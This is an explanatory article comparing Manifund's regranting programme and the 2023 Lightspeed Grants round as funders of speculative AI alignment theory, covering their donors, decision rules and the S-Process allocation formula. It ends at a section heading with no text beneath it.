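# Manifund regranting and the 2023 Lightspeed Grants round as funders of speculative AI alignment theory

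## The two funding programmes and the kind of theory at issue

Manifund regranting and Lightspeed Grants are two philanthropic programmes that began funding AI safety research in mid-2023. Manifund, a small American charity, gave individual experts their own budgets to spend. Lightspeed Grants, a project of the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, had about five evaluators judge one pool of applications and then combined their choices. Their recipients include forecasters, biosecurity groups, policy advocates and people running experiments on language models, but both programmes also funded mathematical and conceptual research on AI whose value nobody could test at the time. People still disagree about whether such programmes or the full-time staff of larger foundations should decide which speculative research of this kind to fund.

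### Alignment and its theory

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Researchers worry that a system could become very capable while pursuing other goals, and that people would then struggle to correct it.

Experimental alignment researchers work with existing systems. They train a model in a new way or examine its internals, and measure what changes. If a training method is meant to make a chatbot deceive its users less, for example, they can count the deceptions before and after training. Theorists start from a description of an agent, often a mathematical one, and try to work out what must be true of any system that fits it, including systems nobody has built.

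One such question is when an agent can trust a proof about its own behaviour. A machine might be designed to act only after proving, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. Before letting it run unattended or build a successor that works the same way, its designers would like it to prove a general guarantee that whenever T proves an action safe, the action is safe. If □P means "T proves P", this guarantee has the form □P → P. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T contains enough ordinary arithmetic and proves □P → P, then T also proves P. The machine can therefore prove the guarantee only for statements it can already prove. If T proved the guarantee for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones.

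Theorists can look for ways around this, such as weaker guarantees or a series of formal systems in which each justifies trust in the one below. Experiments are little help in choosing among these options, because today's language models do not select actions by searching for proofs. The answer might matter a great deal for some future AI design and not at all for others. This is an example of speculative theory, meaning mathematical or conceptual alignment research whose usefulness nobody can yet test on current AI systems, or nobody had tested when it was funded.

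A funder has trouble judging such work even after reading it. *April 2023*, a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), gives an example. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had recommended $100,000 for Vanessa Kosoy, who uses the mathematical theory of learning to study what an aligned agent would be. The money covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for alignment theory, paid the other half. Habryka had engaged relatively little with the core of the research and had found nobody who could explain it straightforwardly. He relied mostly on trust in Kosoy, based on references and the understanding Kosoy had shown in other online discussions. He guessed that the work would expose mistaken assumptions about machine intelligence and so help other researchers choose among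 approaches, and he filed it under "Deconfusion Research". An established fund was therefore already paying for theory before either new programme existed, and Habryka went on to run one of those programmes, Lightspeed.

### Who had money in early 2023

Much of the money for this field came from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. For most of 2022, the prominent new donor was the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The FTX Future Fund (2022) said its main objective for that year was to test new funding models, and it had mainly tried regranting and an open call for applications.

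In regranting, a donor gives a budget to a chosen individual, the regrantor, who alone decides which projects to fund. Manifund credits the Future Fund with pioneering the model and says the fund distributed about $100 million over the six months of its programme.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. According to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), the Future Fund's team resigned in an open letter and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to.

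The remaining funders had more applicants and less money. The Long-Term Future Fund, a committee that makes mostly small grants, averaged 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. It raised its bar at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues estimate that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. By early July 2023 the fund had just under $1 million in reserve, roughly one month's spending, and had put on hold about the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar. An applicant could therefore pass the fund's assessment that summer and still get nothing, at least for a while, so the lack of a grant from an established funder doesn't necessarily mean that the funder rejected the project.

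Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, was the largest funder of AI safety. Funds that made their own decisions also relied on it, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which got about 45% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The fund was trying to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which agreed, as a transitional measure, to give it two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million in total.

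Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped to build Skype, was another major donor. Much of his giving runs through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, given through another charity. The SFF, which calls itself a "virtual fund", collects applications, has a changing group of assessors evaluate them, and sends the resulting recommendations to donors. Lightspeed later adapted the SFF's allocation method, the S-Process, which combines the separate funding priorities of several evaluators.

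### The programmes side by side

Lightspeed opened for applications in early June 2023 and closed on 6 July. Manifund announced its regranting programme in the first days of July, a few weeks after its first regrantors received their budgets.

| | Manifund regranting | Lightspeed Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Early July 2023 | Early June 2023 |
| Money | About $2 million at launch; about $1.9 million in grants from regrantors in 2023 | $5 million announced; $9.62 million recommended |
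| Who paid | An anonymous donor ($1.5 million); Manifund's own budget (about $400,000, mostly from an SFF grant) | Jaan Tallinn, as main funder |
| Who decided | 14 regrantors at launch, each alone, with $50,000 to $400,000 apiece | About five evaluators, with their choices pooled |
| What the public can see | Project, sum, regrantor and written reasons | Recipient and sum; for many grants no stated purpose |

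Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a play-money forecasting website that Austin Chen co-founded. According to Manifund's review of 2023, the regranting programme began after Manifund was introduced that May to an anonymous donor, "D", who had liked the Future Fund's scheme and wanted regrantors of their own. D gave $1.5 million and nominated the five regrantors with large budgets, of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund picked the rest, who had budgets of about $50,000. It wanted a bigger group with more varied contacts, and it was willing to bet on people with little or no record of grantmaking. Eleven people had held these smaller budgets by the end of the year.

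The smaller budgets came from a pool of about $400,000, most of which came from a general support grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists $1,241,000 for Manifold Markets, and the fund's overall list of grants gives Tallinn as the source. Manifund put about a third of that towards regranting. Tallinn therefore paid for most of the smaller budgets indirectly, without having earmarked the money for them.

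There is no evidence that Tallinn gave the $1.5 million. After the launch, Manifold offered a bounty for advice on whom to ask for more money. It listed Tallinn among the funders it was considering and separately mentioned D, the anonymous donor who had already given. This suggests, but does not prove, that D was somebody else. Manifold's charity also held a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund for a different programme, but Chen told readers who asked about FTX money that the regrants would come from the other two sources.

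Lightspeed's finances are simpler, with Tallinn as the main funder. At his request, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) included Lightspeed's results in its own announcement for the second half of the year, which lists $9.62 million in recommendations under Tallinn's name (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). That is almost twice the sum Lightspeed had announced. More money had arrived late in the process, some applicants whom Lightspeed had first turned down received grants, and the published table shows a first and a second tranche. Because the $9.62 million is a total of recommendations, it includes some sums already covered by faster grants made before the round ended. SFF ran its own round at the same time with different evaluators, and it took Lightspeed's decisions into account so that the two would not fund the same thing twice.

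Both programmes were meant to broaden funding in a field with too few funders. They broadened who made the decisions much more than whose money was spent. Apart from D's $1.5 million, nearly all the money can be traced to Tallinn, who was also supporting both host organisations. The same SFF round gave Manifold Markets $1,241,000 and Lightcone $1,733,000. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* offered to help Open Philanthropy hand more decisions to outside experts, but it was unsuccessful, and Lightcone got almost nothing from the foundation for Lightspeed. Lightcone later gave a shortage of operating money as one of its main reasons for not having run a second Lightspeed round.

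Outsiders can check far more of Manifund's grantmaking than of Lightspeed's. Manifund made it a rule to publish every grant with the recipient, the amount, the regrantor and the regrantor's reasons, though one regrantor took part under a pseudonym, Qualy the Lightbulb. It advised people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere. Lightspeed's grants are listed in the SFF table, where the purpose of most grants to individuals is still "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". For example, the table lists $244,500 for "Wang AI Safety Research" with no further detail. Any public record of the reasoning behind such a grant is in what applicants and evaluators wrote elsewhere.

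### Manifund's application to Lightspeed

Manifund itself applied to Lightspeed. Less than twelve hours after regranting launched, Chen asked for $500,000 to give budgets to between five and twenty "offbeat" individuals who were less established than Manifund's existing regrantors or had no link to effective altruism. About 60% of the money would go to new regrantors, 30% to topping up the budgets of those who had done well, and 10% to running costs.

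Chen called funding in effective altruism "overly centralized, opaque, and glacial", a diagnosis that matched Lightspeed's, and he thought regranting looked like the most promising alternative. He hoped to move about $10 million by the end of 2023, in grants that Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF would consider at least comparable to theirs. Established funders were also short of full-time grantmakers, and he argued that finding three or four people who went on to such jobs might alone justify the programme. The application's summary ends with doubt about whether Lightspeed could fund this kind of thing at all, or whether Manifund should go to "Jaan directly".

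Lightspeed did not fund Manifund's request. Manifund lists the pitch among its unsuccessful attempts at fundraising in 2023, next to those to Open Philanthropy and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and the SFF table of Lightspeed grants has no entry for Manifund. Manifund's review gives no reason for the refusal. Chen's own doubt is a plausible explanation, since the money would have gone to people Manifund had yet to choose, for projects that did not yet exist. The evaluators may also have simply preferred other applications.

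Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects across all its programmes that year, about a fifth of what Chen had hoped to move. Three-quarters of that, $1.57 million, went to 27 projects in technical AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists a further $90,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for Manifund's general costs. Regranting has continued every year since, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) gives the programme's total budget to date as $5.2 million, a little over half of what Lightspeed recommended in its single 2023 round.

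## How Manifund lets single experts decide, and the case for it

### From proposal to payment

In the summer of 2023, Jesse Hoogland and three other researchers posted a funding proposal on Manifund's website. They wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms in a neural network during training, was worth pursuing as a branch of alignment research. The public application included the team's record and the ways the work might do harm. The team had applied to Lightspeed and SFF but had no other funding yet.

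Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and one of the five regrantors with large budgets, gave the project $100,000. He had mentored Hoogland at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Three more regrantors then brought the total to $143,200 from their own budgets. None of the four needed anyone else to agree that the project was a good idea.

Other grants start in private. At launch, Manifund expected most of them to begin with a conversation between regrantor and recipient. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* allows a regrantor to write up a proposal on a recipient's behalf, while ordinary donors can only support proposals that applicants have posted. One of the grants Manifund is proudest of began this way. Joel Becker, a regrantor with a small budget, learned that Robert Long, an expert on AI consciousness, had experiments ready to run but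 was unsure whether to ask AI companies for a desk and access to their models. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so Long could do research instead of applying for jobs.

However a grant starts, the regrantor publishes their reasons under set headings for the main points in favour, any reservations, how they chose the amount, and any conflicts of interest. In one Manifund entry about an independent alignment researcher, the regrantor praised the researcher's record and mentioned a recommendation from a trusted contact, but warned that independent work without a mentor often produces little. The regrantor ended by asking other funders to top up the grant, because the regrantor's own budget was running low.

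Legally, the regrantor only recommends a grant, and Manifold for Charity, the registered charity behind the website, makes it. The recipient signs an agreement to use the money for charitable purposes and to stay out of election campaigns, and nearly all recipients also promise not to lobby for legislation. Staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission. Mathematical research seldom raises problems in these checks, but advocacy can. In July 2023 Manifund was still working out how far it could support Holly Elmore, who was organising people in favour of a moratorium on frontier AI and had opened a separate fundraising page in the meantime.

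After approval, the money goes to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it. In 2023 Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it could get money into a recipient's bank account within a week of a recommendation "when needed", which is a best case rather than an average.

### What a regrantor stakes

Regrantors spend a donor's money, so they risk only their own time and reputation on a bad grant. Anyone can look up who backed a failed project and why, which can hurt a regrantor's reputation, although the risk was presumably smaller for the pseudonymous Qualy the Lightbulb. A regrantor's record can also affect their future budget. Manifund raised Hubinger's budget during 2023 because he was finding good projects, and in its pitch to Open Philanthropy that year it proposed doing the same for other regrantors who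 performed well.

The 2023 regrantors were volunteers, whereas the Future Fund had paid its regrantors. Austin Chen said in the comments under the launch announcement that Manifund had gone back and forth on whether to pay them. He could see arguments over whether to pay by the grant, by the hour or by commission, and suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad. Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund, thought regrantors should be paid as the sums grew, because the work was hard.

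The 2023 results give Gooen's view some support. By Manifund's count, the five regrantors with large budgets initiated five grants in total, while the eleven with small budgets initiated eleven with less than a third of the money. Manifund concluded that well-known experts are busy and that even $400,000 is too little to justify much of their time. Hubinger was the exception and started or joined nine grants. Manifund now suggests that a regrantor should have at least five hours a month to spare.

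Since 2026, some regrantors can also put their own money at risk. Manifund's *Why self fund your regranting* (2026) invites people who can donate at least $50,000 to become regrantors of their own donations, with Manifund handling the agreements and transfers.

### Why let one expert decide

The main argument for regranting is that it draws on private information about grantees. Jesse Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), a review of past grants written soon after he joined Manifund, uses the grant to Hoogland's team as his example. A donor can learn from public sources that Hubinger does good alignment research, but neither those sources nor an application form would reveal what Hubinger learned about Hoogland by mentoring him. By giving Hubinger a budget, the donor can use that knowledge. Richardson calls this the "sweet spot" for regranting, and Manifund's 2025 advice to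 regrantors follows from it. Grants should be small and fast, and they should be local, meaning that they come from the regrantor's own network and that larger funders don't already know of the project.

If regranting is valuable because regrantors have private information, it adds little when the grant goes to a famous organisation. Richardson lists three grants that he thinks fitted the programme badly: $200,000 to the research group Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark, $250,000 to a publishing project at the regrantor's own organisation, and $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that already had several funders. Chen added that he thought well of the recipients, but that the quality of such organisations was "already priced in". Adam Gleave, who made the SaferAI grant, defended it by saying that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money, so it had few other sources of funding.

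Gleave's defence describes a second use for regranting, paying for well-known projects that the largest funder won't support. Regrantors do this fairly often. Four of them gave Lightcone Infrastructure a total of $135,000 in the 2025 programme, although Lightcone had been raising far more than $1 million, the level above which Manifund no longer considers an organisation small. Lauren Mangla, who gave $50,000 of the total, wrote that Lightcone has a harder time than most with "the usual suspects". That may be a good reason for a grant, but it depends on the regrantor's freedom to choose and hardly at all on private knowledge.

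Donors had asked why they should give money to part-timers when there are organisations full of professional grantmakers. Manifund replied in its 2026 announcement that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional's last $100,000. This can be true even if the professional is the better judge. A professional who funds the best projects first will eventually be choosing among the weakest acceptable ones, while someone new to grantmaking may know of two or three excellent projects that no funder has seen.

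The strength of this argument depends on how much money the professionals have. In mid-2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was holding back grants that had cleared its bar, so even its last $100,000 was going to fairly strong projects, and a regrantor had to find better ones to improve on it. Manifund expects a great deal of money from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI to reach the field soon. If it does, the professionals' last grants should get worse and the argument should get stronger. The argument also supports adding new regrantors more than it supports giving existing ones bigger budgets, because existing regrantors may have already funded their best private leads. Yet under Manifund's $5 million plan for 2026, 15 proven regrantors would start with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each, so the proven group would receive three times as much in total. Manifund's reason is sensible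 but separate from this argument: it thinks people who have chosen well before will probably do so again.

Publishing the reasons is meant to help recipients raise money from other funders. Hoogland told Richardson that the Manifund money was the team's first research funding and let it start months earlier. He was "pretty sure" the visible backing also played a significant role in winning later grants, including one from SFF. Richardson thinks the team would probably have raised the later money anyway.

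In a smaller case, Gavin Leech wanted at least $8,000 to write a survey of AI safety research in 2024. Two regrantors gave $9,000. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy then saw the project in one of Manifund's forum posts, and the foundation added $5,000. Manifund later wrote that the foundation had funded "the rest", but by Richardson's figures other donors gave $12,000, more than twice as much as the foundation.

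Public endorsements make it harder to tell how many people have judged a project for themselves. Richardson treats support from several regrantors as extra evidence that a proposal is good. But according to Manifund, two of the three people who joined Hubinger in funding Hoogland's team relied on his endorsement, so the support of all four is weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be.

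### Paying for failures with a few successes

Manifund also defends regranting as hits-based giving, in which a donor accepts many failures in exchange for a few very large successes. Suppose a regrantor makes twenty grants of $50,000, each likely to fail, and nineteen achieve nothing. If the last one does $2 million worth of good, the twenty together return twice their cost, but a funder who rejected every project likely to fail would have made none of them.

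Manifund describes itself as betting on "unproven people, speculative projects, and weird funding mechanisms", and its 2025 announcement connects this to letting individuals decide alone. A person who answers to no committee can fund something that colleagues would find too odd, and gets the credit or blame for it. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, reasoned this way in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, which explains his $25,000 grant to a programme that supports basic alignment research. He wrote that some of this research is unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment turns out to be much harder than he expects.

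Successes are hard to measure. Manifund argues that its early grant to Hoogland's team, which became the organisation Timaeus, has by itself more than repaid the whole programme, based on how much money the team's work later attracted. If Hoogland is right that Manifund's endorsement helped to bring in later funders, then some of that money is a result of the grant and cannot also be independent evidence that the research was good. A success counted this way may show that a regrantor was early and persuasive, but it doesn't establish whether the regrantor was right about the research.

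### The argument applied to theory

For speculative theory, these points form an argument with three premises: few people can judge a new research agenda, those people are rarely grantmakers, and when one of them does sit on a committee, the other members' votes dilute their view. If all three are true, a donor who wants to fund good theory should find the people who can judge it and let each decide alone.

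The first premise is true of the technical content. Richardson admits that he is badly placed to say how likely developmental interpretability was to succeed. He relied instead on things outsiders can check: the idea was new, the plan was detailed, the team had relevant experience, and the results would matter a lot if the main hypothesis held. The mathematics was not entirely obscure either, since about 180 people had attended the team's summit on it that year, online or in person, although attending doesn't make someone able to judge the field. Hubinger's endorsement rested partly on his belief that the team was "quite capable of tackling this problem", which is knowledge about people more than about mathematics. A mentor can know this about a team even when few people understand the technical details of its project.

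The premise also creates a problem for regranting, because if few people can judge the research, few can judge the regrantor who chose it. Manifund concedes in its review of 2023 that assessing its regrantors' decisions is really hard, because those decisions depend on expertise that Manifund lacks. A donor who funds an experiment can wait a year and look at the results, but when the grants go to theory that nobody can yet test, the donor may have to renew or cut a regrantor's budget long before knowing whether the grants were any good.

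The second premise holds better for full-time staff than for grantmakers in general. Manifund says that people who know enough to be excellent programme officers could be doing research instead, so foundations struggle to hire them, whereas a regrantor can keep their day job. In a 2026 conversation published by Chen, Oliver Habryka goes further, saying he doesn't believe grantmaking benefits from being a specialised profession, because professionals stop getting direct experience of the work. But part-time experts were making grants before Manifund existed. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) uses a rotating group of part-time grantmakers and says they usually include people actively working in AI safety. Gleave was one of its managers from 2020 to 2022, according to his Manifund biography, before he became a regrantor. The overlap has since grown. In *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026), Manifund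 welcomes grantmakers from Coefficient Giving and other funders, because they too come across projects too small or too strange for their employers.

Simple arithmetic supports the third premise, at least for committees that vote by score. Gooen said in 2023 that members of the Long-Term Future Fund score each proposal, and the fund pays if the average is high enough. In a hypothetical committee of five with a threshold of 7 out of 10, one member understands a new theory and gives it 10. The other four can't tell whether it is any good and give it 5. The average is 6, so the proposal fails, while a familiar project that everyone scores at 7 gets funded. With a budget of their own, the first member could have funded the theory.

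The same averaging protects the fund when the enthusiast is wrong. Gooen, who had seen both systems, rather liked it and felt he did his best grantmaking in a team. Committee members can also defer to whoever knows most, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for Kosoy's theory on Habryka's recommendation. The third premise therefore describes a risk for committees, which is greater if members who don't understand a proposal give it a middling score than if they leave it to a colleague who does.

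### A slow start and the totals since

Speed was one of the programme's selling points, but grants were slow at first. At the public launch, Chen said in the comments that they were already coming more slowly than he had expected. A week later, Manifund reported commitments of about $70,000 across six large grants, out of roughly $2 million. It guessed that the delay arose because regrantors were busy, public write-ups took a while, and each funder was waiting for another to pay ("funder chicken"). Manifund's remedy was a "grantathon", a three-hour evening video call for writing up and reviewing grants together.

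Funder chicken can happen even when everyone agrees about a project. Suppose two regrantors both want it to go ahead, but each would rather spend their own budget on something else. If either expects the other to pay, waiting is the better choice, and if both wait, the project starts late or never. Chen remembers this happening with two new safety organisations, Timaeus and Apollo Research, which everyone thought were obviously good, though it wasn't clear whose budget the money should come from. Such waiting is more likely when one pot of money is split among many independent people than when a single committee controls it, because they can wait for each other as well as for other funders.

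Chen advises funders to think like angel investors, who are glad to get into a good company early. But unlike angel investors, regrantors don't get a stake in what they fund. They get only credit for being first, and have less left to grant.

The delays lasted for most of 2023. Until the final weeks of the year, much of the money for the large budgets looked likely to go unspent. Then three regrantors made a rush of recommendations that exceeded Manifund's remaining funds, so it had to refuse two grants it would otherwise have approved. Manifund doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December, and partly blamed the way it had set the budgets to expire. At a review in September, the anonymous donor had nonetheless judged the grants somewhat better than expected.

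Grantmaking has been steadier since. According to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million in the cycle from April 2025 to June 2026, with some every month. The smallest were $50, and the largest was $200,000, from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda to Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects since the programme began, totalling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 a grant.

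## How Lightspeed combined evaluators' choices, and the case for it

Manifund's regrantors each decided separately whether and when to pay, so they could wait for one another to fund a project. Lightspeed Grants instead collected its evaluators' preferences at the same time and used a formula to divide the cost of any project that several evaluators wanted. A single evaluator could still get funding for a project that none of the others liked.

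### Habryka's case for a pooled round

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, had been making grants for more than five years when he launched Lightspeed, both at the Long-Term Future Fund and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He thought existing funders made applications needlessly complicated and often took months to answer, with no news in between. He considered this especially bad for small experiments, because someone trying out an idea might wait months for money to start and, if the trial went well, months more for money to continue.

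Lightcone therefore designed an application that would take one or two hours. People could ask for anything from $5,000 to $5 million, with or without a charity's backing, and could edit the application after submitting it. Lightcone also held weekly video calls where people likely to worry or procrastinate could fill in the form alongside others. Applicants would hear back within 60 days, around the start of August 2023, or within 14 days if they asked for a fast decision. Habryka hoped that in later rounds most applicants would hear back within two weeks.

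He also thought donors had poor options. They could give to projects run by friends, start their own foundation, or give to a fund like the Long-Term Future Fund and learn little about how it spent the money. Lightspeed would let them read the applications, choose which evaluators to rely on or bring their own, and see the proposed grants before committing any money. They would also avoid funder chicken, because they would no longer have to guess whether someone else was about to fund the same project.

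Finally, Habryka wanted more competition among ways of distributing money from Jaan Tallinn and other donors. He described Lightspeed as a kind of spin-off from SFF, but advised organisations to apply to both because the two had different evaluators. Applying to both gave an unusual project a second chance to find one strong supporter, which could be enough under either system.

Habryka said that Lightcone and the funders had chosen the evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for their networks, which included applicants and their references. He did not name the evaluators at launch, but he assessed applications himself. He did not list knowledge of a particular research field among the criteria, whereas Manifund donors could pick a regrantor for their knowledge of a subject.

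### From funding orders to grants

Each evaluator began by drawing a marginal value function for each project they wanted to support. The function shows how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. Suppose an evaluator thinks the best use of money is $30,000 for a theorist's salary, followed by $40,000 for a forecasting group, and then another $30,000 to hire the theorist an assistant. The priority of the theorist's project then depends on how much funding it already has.

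Each funder decided how much money each evaluator should distribute. The formula then worked in four steps:

1. Spend each evaluator's budget according to that evaluator's own order, as if nobody else were taking part.
2. Wherever several evaluators have put the same dollars into a project, pay the project once and refund the rest. If four evaluators each give it $1,000, the project gets $1,000 and each evaluator gets $750 back.
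3. Spend each evaluator's refund on whatever comes next in their order, still ignoring the others.
4. Repeat until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

For example, two evaluators, A and B, might have $100,000 each. A wants to give $60,000 to a theory project, T, then $40,000 to a mentoring scheme, M, and anything left over to N. B wants to give $40,000 to M, then $60,000 to a policy group, P, and anything left over to Q. On the first pass, both fund M in full, so M has $80,000 but needs only $40,000. The formula returns $20,000 to each evaluator, and A's refund goes to N while B's goes to Q.

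| Project | A's first pass | B's first pass | A's final share | B's final share | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (theory) | $60,000 | – | $60,000 | – | $60,000 |
| M (mentoring) | $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| P (policy) | – | $60,000 | – | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| N | – | – | $20,000 | – | $20,000 |
| Q | – | – | – | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The process stops here because nobody else wants N or Q. If B's next choice had also been N, each evaluator would have put $20,000 into it and got $10,000 back, then put in that $10,000 and got $5,000 back, and so on. N would have ended up with $40,000, provided it could use that much, and each evaluator would have paid half.

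Habryka said that Lightcone had settled on this algorithm after trying many variations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes its own S-Process a little differently. Its algorithm takes turns, distributing some money according to one Recommender's value functions, then some according to the next's ("Recommender" is its word for an evaluator). If A and B took turns in small equal steps and skipped anything that already had enough money, B would finish paying for M while A was still paying for T. A would then skip M and put $40,000 into N, and Q would get nothing. Lightspeed refunded overlaps instead, which made A pay half the cost of M, a project A also wanted.

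In an SFF round, the first result is only a simulation. The Recommenders look at it, vote on which topics to discuss, argue about the projects and change their numbers until the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, funders can draw value functions for the Recommenders, which in effect indicate whose judgment should guide the next dollar. In the conversation that Chen published in 2026, Habryka explained that the funder decides last and can see exactly which grants an extra million dollars would produce. Evaluators should also rank more projects than they expect to fund, because others may cover some of their favourites or a funder may add money late.

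Donors benefit from deciding last because they can read the reasoning and then give less than they had planned, or nothing. Applicants bear the resulting risk, since even a project the evaluators rank highly has no grant until the funders confirm their budgets.

### What one supporter can and cannot do

A committee that averaged scores and required at least a 6 would reject T if A gave it a 9 and B gave it a 2, because the average is 5.5. Under Lightspeed's formula, T gets its full $60,000 from A, and B contributes nothing. The Survival and Flourishing Fund states that its system generally favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, and warns readers not to interpret the resulting grants as the group's average opinion.

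Refunds also give unusual projects some help. If all five evaluators want to fund a project that needs $50,000, each pays only $10,000 and can spend the rest on projects that no other evaluator values, which will often include speculative theory.

Habryka told Chen that SFF's rounds also include a "mean recommender", an artificial participant that averages everybody's preferences. Donors can choose to rely on it, but a donor who relied on nothing else would bring back much of the committee's problem, because B's indifference would again dilute A's enthusiasm for T. The protection for unusual theory therefore comes from both the formula and funders' willingness to back individual evaluators.

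The formula has no safeguard against an evaluator who is enthusiastic and wrong. If each of five evaluators has an independent 10% chance of badly overrating a worthless project, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them will, and one may be enough to get it funded. SFF lets Recommenders publicly disown a grant, which puts an asterisk beside it in the published table, but the grant still goes ahead. The late-2023 table, which also lists the Lightspeed grants, has no asterisks. For most theory, such a mistake would probably waste money and a researcher's time. The argument for giving one enthusiast the final say is weaker for something like a political campaign, because a bad campaign can do harm that evaluators who opposed it foresaw.

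The formula also doesn't help a good theory that no evaluator understands. T gets its money because A happens to be on the panel, and Lightspeed had only about five evaluators. Manifund applicants could approach any of 14 regrantors at launch, several of them alignment researchers. Lightspeed's evaluators could ask references about a project they couldn't follow, but at least one evaluator still had to rank it high enough for their budget to cover it.

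Evaluators can also gain by hiding their preferences. In the example, A might guess that B will pay for M and leave M out of the ranking. A's $100,000 then goes to T and N, B pays for all of M, and N gets $40,000 instead of $20,000. N's extra $20,000 comes at the expense of B's next choice, Q, which gets nothing. If B makes the same guess about A, neither pays, and M gets nothing although both wanted to fund it. Ranking projects simultaneously saves evaluators from waiting for each other, but they still have a reason to let someone else pay.

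Habryka told Chen that funders should take some responsibility for checking whether evaluators are leaving out good organisations in the hope that others will cover them, and he gave this as a reason for having funders move last. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in four SFF rounds, thinks that people can game the system somewhat but not without making it obvious, and credits SFF with shutting out those who try. That seems plausible for a handful of evaluators who discuss their rankings with one another. Gaming would be harder to spot in a larger group, or when only one member claims to understand a theory project, since the others could rank it low without arousing suspicion.

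### The 2023 round

Lightspeed received about 600 requests. The default requests totaled about $150 million, and applicants said they could use up to about $350 million. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million in grants that met the standard he had applied at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, and guessed that he could have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time.

The final table has 95 entries for Lightspeed, totaling $9.62 million and including several six-figure grants for alignment theory. About one request in six succeeded. Even if Lightspeed had spent every dollar on projects from Habryka's list, it would have left between a third and a half of the list, by value, unfunded. A rejection from this round is therefore weak evidence that a project was bad.

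The evaluators were also short of time. One person would have needed 100 hours to spend ten minutes on each of 600 requests. A short form is easier for applicants, but it leaves evaluators with more applications and less material on each. An evaluator can judge a plan for a podcast in ten minutes but may need days to judge a new mathematical approach to agency. Without that time, an evaluator is likely to rely on the applicant's reputation and references, much as Habryka did with Vanessa Kosoy's research at the Long-Term Future Fund.

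The money came in two tranches, the first of about $5.7 million, a little more than the $5 million Lightspeed had announced, and the second of about $4 million. Twenty-seven of the 95 entries had nothing in the first tranche, and many of these are probably applicants Lightspeed had at first rejected.

Applicants who couldn't wait for the round could opt into venture grants, Lightspeed's name for what SFF calls speculation grants. One person with a budget can fund a project immediately, and the round's evaluators judge the grant later. For 2023, Lightspeed used SFF's existing speculation grantors rather than recruiting its own. A grantor's budget would rise or fall depending on whether the evaluators thought well of the grant. The grantors had much of a Manifund regrantor's freedom, except that a panel would soon review their choices.

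To avoid paying a project twice, the organisers offset its fast "speculation grants" against the round's result. The training programme MATS, for example, had $885,000 in speculation grants. Lightspeed's second tranche recommended $297,818 for it and SFF recommended $48,000. Because the speculation grants exceeded the two recommendations combined, MATS was due only the $885,000.

More than 200 applicants asked for a venture grant while staying in the main round. Habryka had warned at the outset that the 14-day promise might mean many quick rejections. At the end of July, Lightspeed told these applicants that venture granting was over. It expected to announce final decisions around 14 August and pay by the end of the month, a week or two later than its original target and less than six weeks after applications closed.

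JJ Hepburn, who founded the charity AI Safety Support, later criticised the round's claim to speed. He thought it unwise to name a programme after the thing its competitors were failing at, because the name raised expectations that were hard to escape. He also found the S-Process an odd choice for fast funding, because as far as he knew nobody had ever run it quickly, and one missing input could delay the whole calculation. A member of Lightcone's LessWrong team had made a milder version of the complaint at launch, suggesting that "Quite Fast Grants" would be more accurate. But Hepburn thought the round was very good overall and wanted Lightcone to run it again. It had given applicants a clear date and kept them informed, which mattered more to him than the length of the wait.

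Habryka replied that Hepburn had misunderstood the system, because it included speculation grants, which were by far the fastest way of deciding grants that he knew of. He said that everyone who asked had heard within two weeks whether they would get a speculation grant, and that the main decisions had come out on the deadline or perhaps a week or two later.

Hepburn and Habryka were largely describing different parts of the same programme. Hepburn's point holds for the main round, which took about as long as a well-run committee might. Habryka's holds for the speculation grants, but those were fast because individuals made them alone, without using the formula. A theorist who urgently needed a salary was sure of a quick answer but not of quick money. To get the money quickly, the theorist had to interest one of the grantors, who would be spending a limited budget on work that was hard to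 assess in two weeks.

### Why no second round followed

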